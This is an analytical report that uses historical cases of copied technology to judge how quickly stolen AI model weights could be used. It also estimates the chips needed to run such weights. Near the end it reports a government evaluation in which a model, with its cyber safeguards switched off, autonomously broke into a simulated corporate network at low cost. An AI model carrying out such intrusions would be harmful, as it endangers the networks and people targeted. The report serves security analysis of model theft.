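The comparison is fair only if the three groups would otherwise have developed alike. Giorcelli and Li argue that accidents and delays decided which plants got Soviet equipment and training. The projects at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, for example, were each supposed to get a copy of the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The Soviet Union shipped two of the furnaces in 1957, but a fire ruined the one for Taiyuan. The Soviet experts came late, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and had trained only the workers at Baotou by the time they had to go home. Gardner Clark, who visited in the early 1960s, saw systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, he wrote, workers were "copying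 Soviet designs and products without thinking", and they scrapped an enormous amount of output.

Giorcelli and Li followed the plants for 40 years and estimated an equation of this form:

log output = plant effect + year effect + β(τ)·M + γ(τ)·K + error

M is 1 for plants that received machinery and 0 for the others. K is 1 for plants that also received training. τ is the number of years since the transfer arrived or should have arrived. β is the advantage of machinery alone over no transfer, and γ is the further advantage of training.

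Machinery alone made no clear difference to output for two years. By the seventh year it had raised output 12 per cent above that of plants with neither transfer, but the advantage then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants that also had training produced 7.9 per cent more than the machinery-only plants within two years, 19.1 per cent more after 20 years and 48.7 per cent more after 40. Productivity changed in almost the same way.

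Part of the difference came from everyday practices that Soviet experts taught. One was a sampling method that cut the time needed to check the chemistry of molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could catch problems before they ruined a batch. Another was regular maintenance, which reduced breakdowns. The lasting gains seem to have come from what the trained plants did once the Soviet machines were out of date. They ran schools for technicians, employed more engineers, and were much more likely to adopt the newer methods of making and casting steel that spread in the 1960s and 1970s. The plants that received only machinery were no more likely to adopt these methods than plants that had received nothing.

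These results warrant caution because the transfers were not random. The three groups of plants looked alike in their planned delivery dates, access to coal, workforce and productivity, and their output had followed similar trends for the five years before the transfers. But Soviet officials could still have sent their few experts first to plants with better managers, which these checks might miss. The 304 plants also belonged to only 20 industrial clusters, so they are not 304 independent observations.

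The figures come from state-owned plants with production targets, which gave managers a reason to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li reply that the reports were for internal use and that the plants' customers could check the deliveries. Separate government records also show that the trained plants were ahead in adopting new technology.

No plant received training without machinery, so the study can show what training added to the machinery, but it can't divide the total value between the two using Shapley's rule.

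A Western embargo lasted until at least 1978, so a steel plant without Soviet training could not simply hire foreign engineers. A company that downloads an open-weight model today can recruit experienced staff and find much of the supporting software online. The steel results therefore probably overstate how long such a company would suffer from a lack of know-how, but they are a better guide to a country under sanctions.

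### What East Germany gained from its spies

East Germany also faced a Western embargo, and its security ministry, the Stasi, used informants to get around it. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimated the economic return, and their working paper of the same title (2017) describes the data in detail. The Stasi's index of scientific and technical information lists 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989 from 2,968 informants, half of whom supplied four items or fewer.

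East German companies could order what they needed. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 informants delivered a chip and information on how to manufacture such chips. The Stasi also set up a branch office at the company.

Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords attached to each item to assign it to one or more of 16 industrial sectors. About two thirds of the items they could assign concerned computers, electronics and office equipment. They then compared the flow of information with the gap in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If G is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity, their preferred estimate in the working paper is

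change in G over the next three years = −0.049·S − 0.589·G + other terms.

S is the number of items the Stasi received over the previous three years per million euros of the sector's output. The other terms allow for differences in patent applications and for lasting differences between sectors and years. A sector whose S was one standard deviation (1.4 items) higher narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points more over three years.

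The Stasi may have sent its spies to sectors that were about to catch up anyway. To test this, Glitz and Meyersson first used only information from informants already active at the start of the period, then used the moments when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects. The flow of information was also unrelated to West Germany's lead over other Western countries, as one would expect if the spying helped only East Germany. Still, 16 sectors is a small sample, and the productivity figures depend on later reconstructions of East German statistics.

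In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson calculate that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The reduction is relative, so a sector at 35 per cent of the Western level would have been at about 30 per cent. The working paper's simulation gave a smaller effect. It put West German productivity 189 per cent above East German productivity in 1989 and estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. The size of the effect on the whole economy is therefore less certain than the finding that espionage helped.

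The equation also implies that the gains would fade without a steady supply of new information. Because of the second term, a sector that narrowed the gap by 10 points through a single burst of information would keep only about four of them after three years and fewer than two after six, though errors in the productivity data may exaggerate this fading. A steady flow at the average rate of 1.5 items would reduce the gap by about 0.049 × 1.5 ÷ 0.589, or 0.12. That corresponds to a ratio about 12 per cent higher than without spying, close to the published estimate.

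A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the gains, and sectors closer to the West German frontier gained the most. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that espionage narrowed the productivity gap in electronics, the Stasi's main target, but left it large. West German productivity in the sector was 416 per cent higher than East German productivity in 1989, and they estimate that it would have been 562 per cent higher without espionage.

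Spying also tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that the programme failed because the secrecy it required clashed with the openness that science needs, and because money went into stealing technology instead of developing it. Glitz and Meyersson agree that espionage reduced East Germany's own research but consider the programme a success overall. They measure research by patent applications, which could fall by more than research does because a company that builds on stolen technology has less to patent.

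### Why one transfer faded and the other paid

The two studies' results may differ because the recipients were very different. Soviet machines alone brought China no lasting gain, while stolen information clearly helped East Germany. East Germany had established companies whose engineers could request a particular chip and study it when it arrived. In Chinese factories in 1957, fewer than 35 per cent of engineering and technical staff had any education beyond technical middle school. The larger gains in East German sectors already close to West German standards fit the same explanation, because those sectors were probably better able to use what they received.

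The transfers also differed in timing and content. The Chinese plants received one generation of machinery and then nothing more from the Soviet Union, while the Stasi delivered new information every year for two decades. Some of that information described how to make things, so it was more like the Soviet training than the machines. Tacit skill was harder to steal, as it was when people copied lasers and nuclear weapons.

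A rival AI developer with stolen weights would resemble the East German companies near the frontier. A group without research staff would be more like the steel plants that had only machinery. It could benefit while the copied model remained competitive, but would then need another copy.

### A copy that works at once

Copied weights perform as well as the original as soon as the holder can run them, unlike anything in either study. The Soviet furnaces needed skilled crews, and the machinery-only plants took more than two years to show a clear gain. East German engineers had to turn documents and samples into products. We therefore can't use the delays in these studies to estimate how long a thief would need to start using a stolen model.

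These studies also measure the wrong outcome for some security questions. Annual output and productivity can show whether a factory keeps up with its competitors, but keeping up matters little to a criminal who needs a model for one cyberattack.

Furnaces and model weights also lose value for different reasons. Furnaces wear out and need maintenance. A weights file works as well after 20 years as on the first day, if there is still hardware to run it, but it falls behind newer models.

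A language model may supply some of the know-how that its new owner lacks. Someone with copied weights can ask the model for help with serving software or a failed training run, while the workers at Tangshan could get no such help from their furnace in reducing scrap. This could shorten the time that a lack of trained staff holds the new owner back, but historical data on steel and microchips can't show by how much.

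## Case histories of copied technology

Statistics on steel plants and espionage give average gains but seldom show what hindered a particular copier. Histories of single projects do this better, especially when they record what the copier obtained, what it still lacked, how long the work took and whether the result matched the original. Scholars tend to choose striking cases, so these histories cannot show how often copying succeeds.

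### Battleships and stealth fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that a rising power can no longer catch up cheaply in advanced weapons by using the leader's research, although it could a century ago. This contradicts what many political scientists assume. The paper argues that imitation saves time and money only under two conditions. The copier must have enough "absorptive capacity", meaning the laboratories, machine tools, test sites and experienced workers needed to turn someone else's design into a working product. The innovator's know-how must also spread before the weapon becomes obsolete.

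Growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Small errors also matter more. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

The John Walker spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the U.S. Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought better machines from a Toshiba subsidiary, in breach of Western export rules. Its submarines became quieter, though some of the improvement had begun earlier.

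Gilli and Gilli test their theory on two rising powers, one of which is Germany before the First World War. The battleship HMS Dreadnought, which Britain commissioned in 1906, had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made every existing fleet obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had held back research on turbines and long-range guns to keep costs down. Germany nevertheless had comparable ships within three to five years. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp was as strong as eight inches of British armour. Germany's chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns, and by 1911 German companies were building modern turbines without foreign partners. On Gilli and Gilli's figures, the British and German fleets fired about equally accurately at Jutland in 1916.

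China had much more foreign technology to work from when it tried to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia, and Russian and Israeli engineers helped it. It started work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017.

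Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 still inferior to the F-22 at that point. Radar could detect it more easily, its flight-control software had faults, and its engines were too weak to sustain supersonic flight without afterburners. China had spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, yet one of the engines meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Imitation also didn't save much money. By outside estimates, a J-20 cost $100–120 million, compared with about $143 million for an F-22.

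Two cases can't establish a trend over a century, and these two differ in more than complexity. Germany in 1906 had some of the world's best steel and chemical companies, while China in the 1990s had experience only with Soviet fighter designs from the 1950s and 1960s. That difference could explain much of the result. Gilli and Gilli also offer a better test, Japan, which led the world in many technologies in the 1980s and had decades of American help with weapons. Its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C on which it was based, and cost at least twice as much. Even the United States would have trouble reproducing some of its own aircraft. It stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and in 2017 the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion.

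### The J-20 since 2019

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal, and Gilli and Gilli replied (*Correspondence*, 2019). Robert Farley argued in The Diplomat (2019) that Gilli and Gilli had paid too little attention to law. In his view, export controls and intellectual property rules also keep a country like China from getting what it needs, so complexity may not be the only obstacle to copying. He added that governments would not need treaties against the spread of weapons if the technology were hard enough to copy.

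Farley also pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli replied that second place may be worth little when a fighter has to hide from the best radar. They added that stealth had spread slowly. A Soviet physicist published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and almost 60 years later no other country had matched the American F-22.

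The objection they heard most often was that a determined state will find a way to copy a technology. Mauro Gilli replied, in an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of *The Diplomat*, that some production techniques take years of experience to master, however much a government wants them. He added that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out how to make a material, or contain instructions that outsiders can't follow.

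China has since made more progress than the article might have led readers to expect. Yeo (2021) reported in *China preps rollout of a new carrier-based fighter jet* that China was showing J-20s with Chinese engines by September 2021. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* judges that the long campaign to build military engines is paying off, even though China has hardly any civil engine industry to support it. RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls the upgraded J-20A technologically mature in *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* and estimates that production rose from about 20 J-20s a year in 2020 to about 120 in 2025. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, cites an analyst who says China had probably received around 500 by mid-2026. The U.S. Air Force has 185 F-22s. China has also flown prototypes of two newer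 fighters, for which it had no finished American aircraft to copy.

The engine remains a weak point. China designed the WS-15 to let the J-20 supercruise, and the engine flew on a prototype in 2023. But the J-20As that rehearsed for the Zhuhai airshow on 4 December 2026 still had the older WS-10 type, according to Newdick's *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*. He thinks the WS-15 may still have problems, or that China may consider the latest WS-10 good enough. James Taiclet, the head of Lockheed Martin, told investors in 2025 that he did not think the J-20 equalled his company's F-35, according to FlightGlobal (2026). He has a commercial interest in that view, and the two aircraft have never fought each other.

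Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply, and the more than 25 years of work on the J-20 support that claim. They were less convincing on how long the American lead would last. It's also unclear how much the stolen designs contributed, because nobody knows how the J-20 would have turned out without them.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

Gilli and Gilli borrowed part of their argument from sociologists who study tacit knowledge. The best-known case in that field is the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory developed in the late 1960s and kept secret until 1970. Once brief details were public, several British laboratories tried to build their own. Harry Collins studied their efforts in *The TEA Set* (1974) and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. Every group with a working laser had been in personal contact with people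 who had already built one. Talking to an intermediary who knew the theory but had no working laser wasn't enough, and some groups failed even with good contacts.

Builders had trouble partly because they did not always know which details mattered. For instance, the wires between certain parts had to be short, but a circuit diagram doesn't show wire length. Someone who had seen a working laser might get the length right by copying its layout, without knowing why it mattered. Collins later watched a physicist who had already built one TEA laser struggle to get a second, nearly identical one to work.

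Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at American nuclear weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers described a craft that newcomers learned over years of working beside experienced colleagues. Computer programs could simulate an explosion, but designers needed judgement to know when to trust the results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design work stopped for a generation, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. A later team would still have the physics and many of the documents but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

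The United States has since had this problem on a small scale. In the 1980s it made a classified material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more to refurbish them, few records of the process remained and almost all the experts had left. Gilli and Gilli report that it took ten years and more than $90 million to make Fogbank again. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even thorough notes might have left it out.

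### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb is evidence that stolen documents can be useful. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project, insisted on copying that design for the first test because it was known to work. Soviet scientists built the bomb without any American designer coming to explain it. It exploded on 29 August 1949 and yielded about 22 kilotons, roughly the same as the American original.

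In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. Its physicists could skip most of the search for a workable design, but they still repeated many of the calculations and experiments. They had to be sure the information was accurate, and most of them didn't know it came from spies. They also learned enough to improve on the copied design, and in 1951 they tested one of their own that was lighter and considerably more powerful.

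Although it had the design, the Soviet project took four years from its full launch in August 1945, longer than the Manhattan Project had needed to invent the bomb. The main cause of delay was producing plutonium, which a better description of the bomb would not have sped up. The Soviet Union first had to find uranium and build a large reactor, which did not start running until June 1948, and then build a plant to extract the plutonium.

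Britain had even better access to the necessary skills, because about two dozen of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. It decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, almost six years later. The comparison with the Soviet Union shows that neither documents nor skilled people could make up for a lack of plutonium. It isn't evidence that documents are worth more than people, because Britain spent far less and also had to build its own reactors.

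### Memory chips and wind turbines

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed Chinese company founded in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, was developing Jinhua's manufacturing process. American prosecutors alleged that engineers took confidential files from Micron, an American memory maker, when they left for UMC, and that UMC and Jinhua used Micron's secrets.

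In October 2018, before any trial, the U.S. Department of Commerce barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. Jinhua had built a factory costing more than $5 billion and was close to starting production. Its American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers within days, UMC suspended the joint work, and by early 2019 the project had stalled. Jinhua needed both the suppliers' machines and the staff who install, adjust and repair them.

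UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Micron settled its own lawsuits against UMC in 2021 and against Jinhua in 2023. In February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case. The theft by Jinhua is therefore unproven, and nobody learned how good its chips would have been because it never reached large-scale production. The case is still good evidence that chipmakers depend heavily on their equipment. ChangXin Memory Technologies, another Chinese company founded in 2016, worked partly from the documents of a bankrupt German manufacturer. It could still buy American machines, and it began producing DRAM in 2019.

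Sinovel, then China's largest maker of wind turbines, had no such bottleneck. It bought its turbines' electrical controls and software from an American company, AMSC, and accounted for more than two thirds of AMSC's revenue. In March 2011, Sinovel abruptly stopped accepting deliveries. That June, AMSC's technicians found a Sinovel turbine in China running a version of AMSC's software that AMSC had not supplied.

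Sinovel had recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. He secretly downloaded the source code, the human-readable form of the software, and adapted it so that Sinovel's turbines could run without AMSC's permission. This took months at most. AMSC's software had been controlling Sinovel's turbines for years, so Sinovel needed no new factory and did not have to work out how the code behaved.

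AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce, because of the theft. An Austrian court sent Karabasevic to prison in 2011. An American jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, and the company agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million. The stolen code had let Sinovel stop paying AMSC, but it could not create demand for Sinovel's turbines. Sinovel was already in decline for other reasons by the time it was convicted, and the Shanghai stock exchange delisted it in 2020.

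AMSC's loss was so large partly because the thief, Sinovel, was its main customer. A company that sells access to a model has millions of customers, and most of them could not run a copy. A large cloud company that buys access and owns the chips to run the model would be more like Sinovel.

### Blueprints and finished products

| Case | What the copier obtained | What it still needed | Time taken | Result |
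|---|---|---|---|---|
| German battleships | The Dreadnought concept and some British equipment | Little that its industry could not supply | 3–5 years | About equal |
| J-20 fighter | Stealth designs, a wreck and foreign help | Engines, software and experience | About 20 years to enter service | Inferior at first; now disputed |
| TEA laser | Published descriptions | Contact with successful builders | Varied | Worked only for some groups with such contact |
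| Soviet bomb | A detailed design | Plutonium and checks of the design | 4 years | Equal |
| Jinhua's memory chips | Micron's secrets, allegedly | American equipment and support | Stalled after about 3 years | No large-scale production |
| Sinovel's turbines | Working software | An engineer to adapt it | Months at most | Worked on existing turbines |

Sinovel is the only copier in the table that obtained a finished product. The others had a design, a description or an example, and had to build the product themselves. Every stage of that work can go wrong, and the copier needs skill to find out why. Copied weights are also a finished product, identical to the original, so the delays with the J-20, the TEA laser and the steel plants are poor guides to how soon a thief could use stolen weights.

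Copied software is easy to use only if the copier has a machine that suits it. An F-22's flight-control software would be useless in a J-20, which has different wings, engines and sensors. AMSC's code worked because Sinovel's turbines already used it. AI models are closer to the turbine case, because the same kinds of chips can run many companies' models. A thief might still have to adapt the serving software if the developer used chips of its own design. An army would find it harder to put a stolen model in a drone, because the model would be only one of many components. Gilli and Gilli expect this kind of integration to take heavy investment and much trial and error.

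The other histories are more relevant to the knowledge needed to train a successor. A description of a new architecture, like the published accounts of the TEA laser, helps but may omit details that its authors have not noticed. Stolen training code and settings are more like what Fuchs handed over. They could spare a capable rival many failed experiments, but the rival would still need the computing power for the training run, as the Soviet Union still needed plutonium.

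Training know-how may nevertheless spread faster than engine-building skill. Much of the process is already in code, and a developer can repeat a small training run much faster than a factory can build and test another turbine. Secrecy agreements do little to slow the spread. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that they may protect specific information but not the tacit expertise and general methods that researchers take to their next job. Gilli and Gilli would reply that one defector knows only a fraction of a large project such as the F-35, which employed more than 6,000 engineers. That objection is weaker if a rival can hire a whole team, or if the leading developers already use similar methods.

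Sinovel evidently expected to keep needing such expertise. Besides obtaining the code, it offered Karabasevic a multi-year contract reportedly worth about $1.7 million. The software could run Sinovel's existing turbines, but AMSC would no longer fix faults or write the next version.

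## Calculations of the computing power needed to use copied weights

Sinovel already owned the turbines that AMSC's software could run, but someone with copied weights needs chips. They can estimate how many from the model's size and the amount of work it has to do. Depending on the work, they may need anything from a single machine to hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Memory and arithmetic

Two formulas give a first estimate:

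memory for the weights ≈ total parameters × bytes per parameter

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Parameters are the learned numbers that make up the weights. The factor of 2 is there because the model multiplies an input by each parameter and then adds the result to a running total. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, which divides most of the weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) multiplies the second formula by the number of output tokens to estimate the computing power needed for an answer. The result is too low for long answers because the formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones.

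Consider a model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, at one byte each. The weights take up 1 terabyte, and each token requires 100 billion operations. A chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can therefore produce at most

(3 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 10¹¹ = 3,000 tokens a second.

If each agent produces 50 tokens a second, one chip can run 60 agents and a 16-chip system can run 960. A million agents would need about 17,000 chips.

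Sixteen chips is a realistic size for such a system. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them can hold the weights with 280 gigabytes to spare. The experiments in *You don't need long context* (2026) needed sixteen H100s to run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on long inputs. Developers can shrink the file by using fewer bytes per parameter, but models have also grown. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the hosting company Umans gives the size of the newer Kimi K3 file as 1.56 terabytes, which works out at about 2.8 trillion parameters. The file is slightly too big for a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

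A single user who accepts slower output needs much less computing power. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) describes a local machine that splits the work between CPUs and GPUs. It ran the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 for one user at about 22 tokens a second.

### Why real systems serve fewer agents

The figure of 3,000 tokens a second assumes that arithmetic is the only limit. But a chip also has to fetch the weights from its memory, which often takes longer. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analysed a DeepSeek-style model with 671 billion parameters on Nvidia's H20 chips, serving 64 requests at once, and found that memory traffic limited how fast the model generated text.

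Serving software reduces this work by batching, which means reading the weights once to produce the next token for many users. Each user has a key-value cache, the saved computation from the conversation so far, and the chips must read every user's cache separately.

In the example, these limits reduce the number of agents the system can serve from 960 to about 280. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips can read 38.4 terabytes a second from memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), so sixteen can read about 77. With hundreds of users, almost every group of weights is in use, and reading the full terabyte takes 13 milliseconds. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds, which leaves 7 milliseconds to read the caches, enough for about 540 gigabytes. If each agent has 27,000 tokens of history, and each token takes up 70 kilobytes, as in the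 DeepSeek-style model, each cache is 1.9 gigabytes, and the system can read about 280 of them in that time. Some newer models read only part of the cache for each token, so a system running them could serve more agents.

Measurements vary even more widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while maintaining a minimum speed. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. The inputs averaged about 27,000 tokens. Nvidia reports that its GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 only 1.4. At the H200's rate, the 16-chip system would run 22 agents.

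The GB300's result is close to the 60 in the example only because the GB300 is a far more powerful chip than the example assumes. The H200's result is probably too low, because Artificial Analysis set up that chip itself and warned that better settings might improve its score, while Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300.

DeepSeek's published figures for its own service are much closer to the formula. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial copy of the company's account, reports that an average of about 1,814 H800 chips produced 168 billion output tokens in one day. That is about 1,070 tokens a second per chip, roughly a quarter of the formula's maximum for a model with 37 billion active parameters. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so each chip served about 51 users at a time.

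A chip produces fewer tokens in total when it serves each user faster. In one of SemiAnalysis's tests, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated the trade-off between speed and cost for several popular models. SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives results at 50 tokens a second per user, for chats with about eight input tokens for every output token. Counting only output tokens, a B200 served roughly four users at that speed, or six with better serving software.

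| Basis of estimate | Tokens a second per user | Users or agents per chip | Chips for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, with the example's chip | 50 | 60 | 17,000 |
| DeepSeek's own service, H800 | 20–22 | about 51 | 20,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chat, B200 | 50 | 4–6 | 160,000–280,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, coding agents, H200 | at least 20 or 30 | 1.4 | 714,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, coding agents, GB300 | at least 20 or 30 | 57.5 | 17,400 |

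The speeds for coding agents are uncertain because Artificial Analysis gives the target as 20 tokens a second and Nvidia as 30. Coding agents also pause while their tools run and reuse most of their earlier computation, so a chip can serve more of them than their long inputs suggest. Very long inputs still greatly reduce output. With DeepSeek-V3 on 64 chips, *The qs Inequality* (2026) found that output at 128,000 tokens of context was less than 1 per cent of output at 1,000.

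The formula can therefore show whether a model will fit on a given machine, but it can overstate the number of agents by a factor of forty. Anyone planning to use a stolen model on a large scale would need to know which chips they could get and how long the inputs would be.

### When capability comes from inference

Having a copy of a model's weights saves the cost of training it. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this saving would matter less if developers improved their models mainly by spending more on inference. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do better on hard problems when they generate more tokens before answering, and whoever runs the model pays for those tokens.

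Ord imagined that training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4 while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he estimated falls about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for all the inference, which would cost far more than the theft had saved if they used the model as heavily as people use today's leading models.

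He offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Each tenfold increase in inference, or one order of magnitude, counts as about 0.7 orders of pre-training, so a hundredfold increase counts as 1.4 orders, or a factor of about 25. The 0.7 is rough. Earlier research suggested values between 0.5 and 1, so the same hundredfold increase could be worth 10 to 100 times more pre-training. Extra inference helps most with long, methodical tasks and with tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many methods eventually stop improving, however much inference they use.

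Under Ord's rule, a group with few chips also has a reason to steal better weights. If its own model had a tenth of the leader's pre-training, the group would need 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times as much inference on every task to match the leader through inference alone. With a stolen copy of the leader's model, it wouldn't need that extra inference. Ord's argument is strongest if the leading models have similar pre-training and differ mainly in how much inference their owners can run.

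He also considers the opposite case, in which developers use the extra inference during training. A developer can let a model work on problems for a long time, train a new model to reach the same answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It played 4.9 million games against itself, searching possible moves to improve on its network's first guesses, and the developers trained the network on the results. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 with search. The network alone, without looking ahead, reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

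Training had built much of what the search found into the network's weights, so someone who stole them could have played at a professional level with almost no computation per move. They would still have needed the search to reach the top rating. Ord is unsure how well this kind of training would work for language models. If it works well, stolen weights become more valuable, because the owner has already run the inference that improved them.

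Current models show signs of both cases. In post-training, developers train models on the models' own attempts at problems, which puts the benefit into the weights. Inference per task has also grown. Nvidia reports that an agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

How much a thief saves also depends on how often they use the model. Ord writes the total computing cost roughly as

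C ≈ ND + post-training + dNI,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions and I the number of tokens per answer. A thief avoids the first two terms and pays the third. With Ord's rough figures of 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, inference costs more than pre-training only after 10 billion answers. DeepSeek's service would have produced that many tokens in about two months, but a criminal group might never do so.

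### A network attack for $168

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has measured the cost of breaking into a simulated company network, a type of task that a criminal might want done only a few times. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as having strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

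AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards, as a thief would try to do. But no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attack could therefore cost more or fail, though even a hundred attempts at $168 each would cost only $16,800.

A thief would also lack OpenAI's economies of scale. GPT-6.2 Astra's size is not public, so this estimate assumes that it fits on sixteen H200s and runs as fast on them as in the test. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives a retail rental price of $2.05 per chip-hour. At that price, renting all sixteen chips for the quickest run would cost about $174. That is more than three times the original $50, but a criminal could easily afford it.

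The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network. The newer model probably succeeded because of its weights, since the inference was cheap. Ord's argument therefore offers little reassurance for this kind of task, as he recognizes. He notes that someone with a single question could generate trillions of tokens before the cost became noticeable beside that of training. Many thieves still couldn't afford that much inference. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs 30 cents per million tokens on a B200 at 50 tokens a second per user, so a trillion tokens would cost $300,000.

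In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, called the cost of inference "negligible" once an attacker has the weights, at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. He was most worried about someone using a model to do "something terrible", which they could still do after the developer had released a better one. The AISI result supports him on the cost of a single attack, but his estimate would be misleading for a thief who wanted to run a million agents.

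### Falling prices and rented chips

The cost of a successful attack has fallen quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on an AISI network in three of ten attempts. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that each success cost $2,900 to $3,500, more than the $1,750 to $2,625 he expected a human expert to charge. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on a harder network was $168. This comparison doesn't show how much the price of each token fell, because Bowley's figures are rough and part of the drop came from Astra succeeding every time.

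Newer chips also lower that price. In the AgentPerf results, the GB300 served about 24 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200. Software can matter as much as hardware. SemiAnalysis found that engineers at the chipmaker AMD made DeepSeek-V4 run more than 100 times faster on the company's chips within 26 days of the model's release. A thief keeping a stolen model secret could not ask AMD for such help, although public serving software might already suit a model with a familiar architecture.

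Falling prices make a stolen model cheaper to use, but they also reduce the need to steal one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks and cost much less to run. Waiting a few months would therefore be simpler for some attackers than stealing the weights.

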